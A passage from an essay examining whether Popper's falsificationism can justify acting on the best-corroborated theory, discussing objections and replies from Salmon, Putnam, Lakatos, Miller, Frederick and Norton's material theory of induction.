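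That answer works if nobody has a rival theory. But suppose someone proposes a theory that matches ordinary mechanics until midnight tonight, after which people who jump out of windows float gently to the ground. This theory is also unrefuted. It and ordinary mechanics contradict each other, so we can't tell from the contradiction alone which to give up.

Forrester also argues that solving a practical problem takes much more than prediction. We have to guess at a solution and then keep checking whether it works. This is good advice when failures show up early enough to correct, but the woman at the window will not have a chance to correct hers. Salmon's own example was the first atomic pile, built at the University of Chicago in 1942. Before starting it, the scientists had to predict whether they could control the chain reaction or whether it would spread to the surrounding materials and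 engulf the city.

### Predictive content and predictive import

Salmon and Popper disagreed partly about wording. In 1968 Salmon wrote that, by Watkins's own account, corroboration has "predictive import" in practical decisions. Popper objected that theories have predictive import but statements about their corroboration do not. He accepted that such statements "motivate and justify our preference" for one theory over another.

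Salmon replied by separating two ideas. A statement has predictive content if it says something about the future, as "bread will nourish tomorrow" does. He agreed that a report of past tests has no predictive content. A rule has none either, since it does not state anything. But a rule can have predictive import, in the sense that it affects which predictions we make. "For practical purposes, use the better corroborated theory" says nothing about tomorrow, yet anyone who follows it will make different predictions from someone who follows the opposite rule. (Salmon's first example was the request "No smoking, please", which predicts nothing but may keep a room free of smoke. It fits less well, because the request changes what happens and not what anyone predicts.)

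Popper is right that reports of corroboration contain no prediction, but he also tells us to choose our predictions by them, and that advice needs a defence. The advice is a rule, and rules are neither true nor false. Salmon therefore asked for a vindication, a demonstration that the rule suits its purpose, which is what Reichenbach had tried to provide for induction. Salmon thought that the problem of rational prediction remained unsolved without one.

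Popper's writings contain the beginnings of a vindication. He suggested that his method might make it reasonably certain that a true theory, if someone proposes it, will be among the survivors. This is plausible, since a true theory cannot fail a test unless we make a mistake, such as accepting a false report. So if we want to avoid losing true theories, it makes sense to discard only those that fail. But the midnight theory about bread will also be among the survivors tonight. The argument vindicates discarding refuted theories but doesn't help us choose among the rest. Reichenbach's vindication had a similar weakness, since many rules that converge in the long run give different predictions for the next case.

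Salmon wondered why Popper found it so obvious that corroboration should guide action, and suspected that the reason was Popper's realism. Popper had written in his autobiography that a realist is bound to believe in "a cosmos rather than a chaos", by which he meant regularities. He had also written that realists will act on the theory that has stood up best, because they have nothing better or nearer to the truth. If Popper's confidence came from his realism, Salmon thought, he was relying on a version of the principle that nature is uniform and was closer to traditional inductivism than he admitted.

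*Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), a defence of Popper, answers that realism is itself a conjecture, which we should keep only while it withstands criticism. It adds that someone who believes there are regularities need not believe that observations imply anything about the future. This seems right, because we can believe that nature has regularities without knowing which ones. A world in which all bread turned poisonous at midnight could still be orderly. But then realism cannot explain why we should act on the best corroborated theory either. Salmon's suggestion does not show that Popper was secretly an inductivist, but the reply to it leaves the rule of acting on the best corroborated theory without a vindication.

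### Putnam on accepting a law

Putnam reached a similar conclusion from what scientists do when they accept a law. In *The 'corroboration' of theories* (1979), the reprint of his 1974 paper, he quotes Popper as saying that he was interested in science and philosophy only because he wanted to learn about "the riddle of the world". Putnam thought these problems were more than riddles of purely theoretical interest. He argued that when scientists accept a law, they are recommending that other people rely on it, often in practical matters. We likewise use words such as "knowledge" and "probability" to settle whether to rely on an idea confidently, rely on it cautiously, or check it first.

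In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper treated the practical application of a theory as one more test of it. This is correct from a theorist's point of view, since a bridge's collapse may refute a theory, but the people crossing the bridge want to know beforehand whether it will hold. Putnam wrote that if passing severe tests did not even suggest that a law was likely to pass further tests, including those involved in applying it, Popper would be right but science would be "a wholly unimportant activity". The lecture notes *Hume, Popper, Putnam* (2005) put the point as a question: how can we entrust our lives to a bridge if we have no reason to believe the science behind it?

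Salmon had argued that Popper's rule for action lacks a defence. Putnam made the stronger claim that accepting a law cannot be separated from relying on it, so that anyone who accepts a law because it has passed its tests has already made an inductive inference. Putnam was partly describing how scientists behave, and Popper could reject the description, since he had always said that scientists should accept laws only tentatively. Hume also agreed that people rely on past experience all the time and asked what entitles them to do so, and the fact that scientists recommend laws to one another does not answer that question.

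Popper replied to Putnam in the same volume. He wrote that choosing one theory over its competitors is "an act of preference", and that any such preference is itself a conjecture of a higher order. So a scientist who chooses a theory is making another guess, as open to criticism as the theory, and is not inferring that the theory is true or probable.

This answers the charge that every acceptance is an inductive inference, since a guess is not an inference. But if the higher-order conjecture is that the theory has done better than its rivals in tests so far, it may well be true without showing whether the bridge will hold. If the conjecture is that the theory will do better in use, it is relevant to the bridge but has rivals of its own. One is that the best-tested theories make the best guides until midnight tonight and the worst afterwards. That conjecture also agrees with everything observed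 so far, and Popper would need a reason to set it aside.

### Forecasts for governments

Norton applies Salmon's objection to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the world's governments. Its 2021 report on the physical science runs to nearly 2,400 pages and draws on more than 14,000 publications. Popper's name appears in it once, in a sentence that lists falsifiability among five values scientists look for in a theory. The panel grades its findings by how certain it considers them. It expresses confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high" and, where it can, also gives a probability. "Likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90, and "virtually certain" at least 99.

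Popper's account does not allow such grades for general theories or forecasts derived from them, because he denied that passing tests makes a theory probable. Norton takes the panel's practice as evidence that science is inductive. It is good evidence that climate scientists reason inductively and trust the results, but a follower of Popper can reply, as Hume would, that trusting a method does not justify it. Several of the findings Norton quotes also concern the past, such as the virtually certain warming of the upper ocean since the 1970s.

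The forecasts pose a greater difficulty for Popper. The panel predicts that the planet will keep warming if people keep acting as they have, and it makes this prediction so that governments can act on it. Norton doubts that the panel could persuade them by saying only that nobody has yet refuted the theories behind the forecast. Popper could add that the theories have passed severe tests, and that any rival forecast resting on a refuted theory should be set aside. But if a minister asks why a theory's success in past tests should affect policy for the next fifty years, Popper has to answer that there is no good reason to expect the best-tested theory to succeed.

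A government also has to decide how much to do. To choose the height of a sea wall, it has to weigh the cost of building higher against the chance that a flood would come over a lower wall. The government can use Popper's rule to decide which theory to prefer, but it cannot use a theory's degree of corroboration to work out how high to build, because that degree is not a probability.

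## Later attempts to meet the objection

Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, asked Popper in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (Lakatos, 1978) to make one extra assumption, which would have let him give the minister a better answer. Lakatos first wrote the essay for the 1974 volume that also contains Popper's replies to his critics.

### A whiff of inductivism

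Lakatos compared Popper's method to a game whose rules do not imply that people who follow them will get nearer to the truth. Around 1960, Popper had defined a theory's verisimilitude, or nearness to the truth, as roughly the amount of truth among its consequences minus the amount of falsehood. Under this definition, Newton's theory could be false and still be nearer to the truth than Kepler's. However, this definition of progress does not provide a way to recognise it.

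Lakatos proposed to fill the gap with the conjecture that a higher degree of corroboration is a sign of greater verisimilitude. He called this conjecture a "whiff of 'inductivism'" and compared corroboration to the birds above Columbus's ship, which suggested that land might be near. If the conjecture is true, an engineer has a reason to use the best corroborated theory, because it is probably nearer to the truth than its rivals.

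Lakatos argued that Popper's regress argument refutes only people who claim to have proved a principle of induction. A conjecture needs no proof, and Popper already accepted laws and basic statements without proof. Lakatos asked why Popper should treat "nothing travels faster than light" as respectable science but dismiss "physics is nearer to the truth than astrology" as animal belief.

Watkins had tried to do without an inductive principle. He held that all statements about the external world are equally uncertain, but that we can still have good reasons to prefer one to another, and even to think it closer to the truth. Lakatos replied that these reasons come from the rules of the game of science. He could not see how we could have good reasons to think one hypothesis closer to the truth than another if both were equally uncertain.

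Popper conceded part of the objection. *The Tension Between Falsificationism and Realism* (Early, 1999) collects the relevant passages from his 1974 replies. In them, Popper wrote that corroboration may be taken as "an indication of verisimilitude", though not as a measure of it, and that any such estimate is a guess. In a note on Einstein's theory, he argued that it could hardly have predicted such precise measurements correctly unless there was some truth in it. He admitted that "there may be a 'whiff' of inductivism here", introduced by the vague assumption that reality is in some respects similar to what science tells us.

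This is a large concession. According to Early, the philosopher Anthony O'Hear asked in 1982 why we may not also rely on the findings of science if we may conclude this much about reality. Lakatos had seen only Popper's earlier moves in this direction, including a 1969 addendum in which Popper said that corroboration can justify our choice of theories. Lakatos objected that Popper still regarded corroboration as a mere record of tests. Popper needed a further claim about the world to get from that record to an estimate of verisimilitude, and he had not stated one.

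Lakatos admitted that his own principle had little content, and he quoted Russell's remark that postulating what we want has the advantages of theft over honest toil. Nobody could refute the principle, because nobody can compare a theory's corroboration with its real distance from the truth. It explained why scientists follow the rules of science but gave them no way to criticise those rules.

Popper's definition of verisimilitude also failed. Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently showed in 1974 that, under it, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. A false theory that gains a true consequence also gains a false one, since we can join the new truth to one of the theory's falsehoods with "and". Even with a better definition, a theory could be closer to the truth overall and still be wrong about a particular bridge. The midnight theory about bread has passed the same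 tests as the ordinary theory, so Lakatos's principle does not distinguish between them.

Two of Lakatos's associates also thought that practical reliance needs more than Popper offered. Elie Zahar wrote in 1997 that theoretical science can manage without an inductive principle but that in technology "the notion of reliability remains unavoidable". John Worrall titled a 1989 paper "Why Both Popper and Watkins Fail to Solve the Problem of Induction". Danny Frederick, who quotes Zahar in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, notes that even Watkins had similar misgivings by 1999. Frederick answers that they all want theories we know we can rely on, and that Hume showed there are none. This answer overlooks that a builder can want the more reliable of two theories without asking to know that either is safe.

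In *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist 'Induction'*, Schramm argues that critical rationalists, the followers of Popper who identify rationality with openness to criticism, have only two options. They can say, as Alan Musgrave does, that surviving criticism makes a theory reasonable to believe, which makes them inductivists, or they can follow David Miller and offer no solution. Schramm's reason is that Hume asked whether people's observations make it reasonable for them to believe laws. Popper turned this into a question about which statements follow from which, and inductivists had never disagreed with him about that.

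### Miller's headache

Miller (2007), in *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice*, rejects the question of which theory to act on because, in his view, we do not act on theories. We invent proposals for action and use theories to eliminate the bad ones. If our knowledge rules out every course of action but one, we should take it. Miller concedes that this rarely happens, and that critical rationalism "has no well developed account of practical decision making", especially where the outcome is uncertain.

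Miller's example is a choice between two headache cures, aspirin and mackerel-and-marmalade macaroons. If nobody has tested the macaroons, preferring aspirin because it has worked before "looks horribly like an appeal to induction", and Miller will not reject the macaroons merely because they are untested. He advises criticising both proposals as severely as possible, and suspects that what we know of biochemistry already rules out the macaroons.

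But eliminating a proposal, unlike refuting a theory, requires relying on a prediction. An observed black swan refutes the law that all swans are white. Nobody has yet eaten today's macaroon, so a critic of the proposal to eat it has to use biochemistry to predict its effects. Biochemistry has unrefuted rivals that agree with it about the past but not about the future. One of them implies that aspirin will stop working this afternoon, and we can construct a similar rival for any other remedy. If critics could use any unrefuted theory to eliminate proposals, no proposal would survive. The critic therefore has to choose which theories to use, and Salmon wanted Popper to defend that choice.

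Suppose doctors have thoroughly tested aspirin and macaroons as headache cures, and that aspirin clears 99 per cent of headaches and macaroons 2 per cent. Almost everyone would take the aspirin, but Miller finds it hard to explain why. If aspirin always worked, it would follow that it will work today, but a 99 per cent success rate entails nothing about today's headache, which may be one of the few that only macaroons would clear. So the percentages do not rule out the macaroons. This would be true even if we knew that the percentages would stay the same in future, so Miller has a problem here in addition to Hume's.

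Someone who always takes aspirin will have fewer headaches in the long run, but that is little help with a one-time decision. Popper allowed probabilities for single events, which he called propensities. If we conjecture that aspirin has a propensity of 0.99 to clear today's headache, we have a clear reason to take it. But that conjecture also has unrefuted rivals, and Miller does not use it.

He argues from insurance instead. A traveller who has insured her suitcase against loss can plan as if it will arrive, because the insurer will compensate her if it does not. She could in principle insure against its safe arrival and plan as if it will be lost, but this would cost far more, since most suitcases arrive. A prudent traveller buys the cheaper policy and so assumes that the more frequent outcome will occur.

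In the headache example, if we ignore the insurer's profit, £100 of cover against failure would cost about £1 for aspirin and £98 for macaroons. But aspirin is cheap to insure only because the insurer expects the past percentages to continue, so the argument merely leaves the induction to the insurer. Miller admitted to "grave doubts" about the argument and asked his audience to explain what was wrong with it.

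Sepetyi (2021), in *Karl Popper's solution to the problem of induction*, thinks Miller has departed from Popper. On this reading, Popper gave up the demand for a final justification but kept reasons for preferring one theory to its competitors, whereas Miller drops reasons altogether and relies only on deducing false consequences. Sepetyi believes Miller's approach leads to absurd results. Sepetyi is probably right about Popper, who often wrote of reasons for preferring a theory. But Salmon had already asked why such reasons should matter to someone choosing a cure.

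### Stairs or window

Frederick gives up the requirement to act on the best-tested theory. He argues in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* that this requirement contradicts the rest of Popper's philosophy, which encourages scientists to try to refute even their best theories. A scientist who does this is trying to bring about something the theory rules out, so according to Frederick she is rationally acting against it. He mentions Galileo, who built a telescope although Kepler's optics supposedly ruled it out, and Edison, whose electric light scientists had thought impossible. Frederick concludes that we may act on the best-tested theory, since it might be true, or against it, since it might be false.

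The contradiction is less clear than Frederick suggests, because people can test a theory without acting as if it were false. Eddington's party photographed the eclipse to find out which theory was right, and relied on a good deal of well-tested optics. Popper could have one rule for people who want information and another, to act on the best-tested theory, for people who want a result. Frederick has a better argument against the second rule. He points out that it makes sense only if we assume that the theory will go on succeeding, and Popper denied that we have any reason to assume this.

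If the woman at the window could take the stairs instead, Frederick would count taking them as rational, but he would have no grounds for calling it irrational to jump.

Frederick replies to this kind of example that anyone who wants to refute Galileo's law of free fall can do it in many ways without jumping out of a tenth-storey window. That is true, but the woman is not trying to refute anything. Even if she were, her reason for dropping a stone instead would be that the jump would kill her, so she would be relying on the same theories that Frederick permits her to act against.

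Frederick could accept this result. His position is consistent, and if Hume is right that past falls give us no reason to expect anything of the next one, it is hard to see how jumping could be irrational. But then his answer to the question of which theory to act on is that any choice will do, which doesn't help a builder who asks which design is safer.

### Norton's local facts

Popper, Miller and Frederick all accept that Hume's argument defeats every kind of induction, but Norton does not. He thinks that Russell, Reichenbach and Popper assumed that good inductive inferences must follow some universal rule, for example that the future will resemble the past. If there is no such rule, nobody has to justify one by applying it to itself or by appealing to ever higher principles, as in Popper's regress. Norton concludes that Hume's problem cannot be set up.

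In Norton's "material theory of induction", each inference is licensed by a fact about its particular subject rather than by a universal rule. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (2025) explains this with Norton's example of bismuth and wax. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, a chemist can safely infer that other samples will too. An inference of the same form about wax would be poor, because "wax" refers to many different mixtures, whereas bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same melting point.

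Norton finds the same pattern in Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Pigeon breeders produce new traits by choosing which birds breed, and Darwin inferred that scarcity has a similar effect in the wild. The analogy is good because animals in general inherit traits, and both breeders and scarcity affect which animals survive to pass them on.

According to Norton's theory, we should expect tomorrow's loaf to nourish us because it contains starch, and the way our bodies digest starch does not depend on the date. The theory also lets climate scientists call a forecast "likely" when they know enough about the climate to support it, so a government can use the forecast to decide how high to build a sea wall.

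Popper's view of prediction was fairly close to Norton's. As Sepetyi points out, Popper never denied that past observations are relevant to the future. He thought they mattered only through theories, which are guesses. If we strengthen the fact about elements to "all samples of an element melt at the same temperature", the conclusion about bismuth follows by deduction, and Popper could accept every step. He and Norton would still disagree about the strengthened premise, which Popper would regard as a conjecture and Norton as inductively supported.

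Chemists learned about the melting points of elements from earlier observations, and that inference needed its own fact to license it. *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) discusses replacing one principle of uniformity with many. This may only turn Hume's circle into a regress, since each principle needs a justification, and it is not clear that the change weakens the sceptic's argument.

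Norton answers that the facts in a mature science form a network with no top or bottom, not a chain leading back to a first induction. Each proposition has evidence in its favour and a fact that licenses the inference from that evidence, and this fact has its own support elsewhere in the network. In a young science, scientists also use some hypotheses provisionally while they look for support for them. Once every proposition has support, Norton sees nothing further to justify. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024), he argues at length that the network contains no harmful circle or endless regress.

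This is a good answer to someone who doubts one inference and accepts the rest of science, but a weaker one to someone who doubts all inferences at once. Suppose we add to every law in the network, including the laws that justify our inferences, a clause that changes it at midnight. The altered laws support one another just as the original laws do, so mutual support gives us no reason to choose one network over the other for tomorrow.

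We might prefer the original network because it is simpler, but simplicity depends on our vocabulary, as Norton also holds. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) considers what this would mean for statisticians who prefer simple curves. If Norton is right, they can justify their preference only by first assuming that their subject favours simplicity.

Norton could refuse to defend the whole network at once, arguing that this would be the kind of universal justification he rejects. Scientists may never need such a defence, since they always question one part of their knowledge while relying on others. But Hume asked about all inferences from experience, so a sceptic can still say that Norton has declined to answer.
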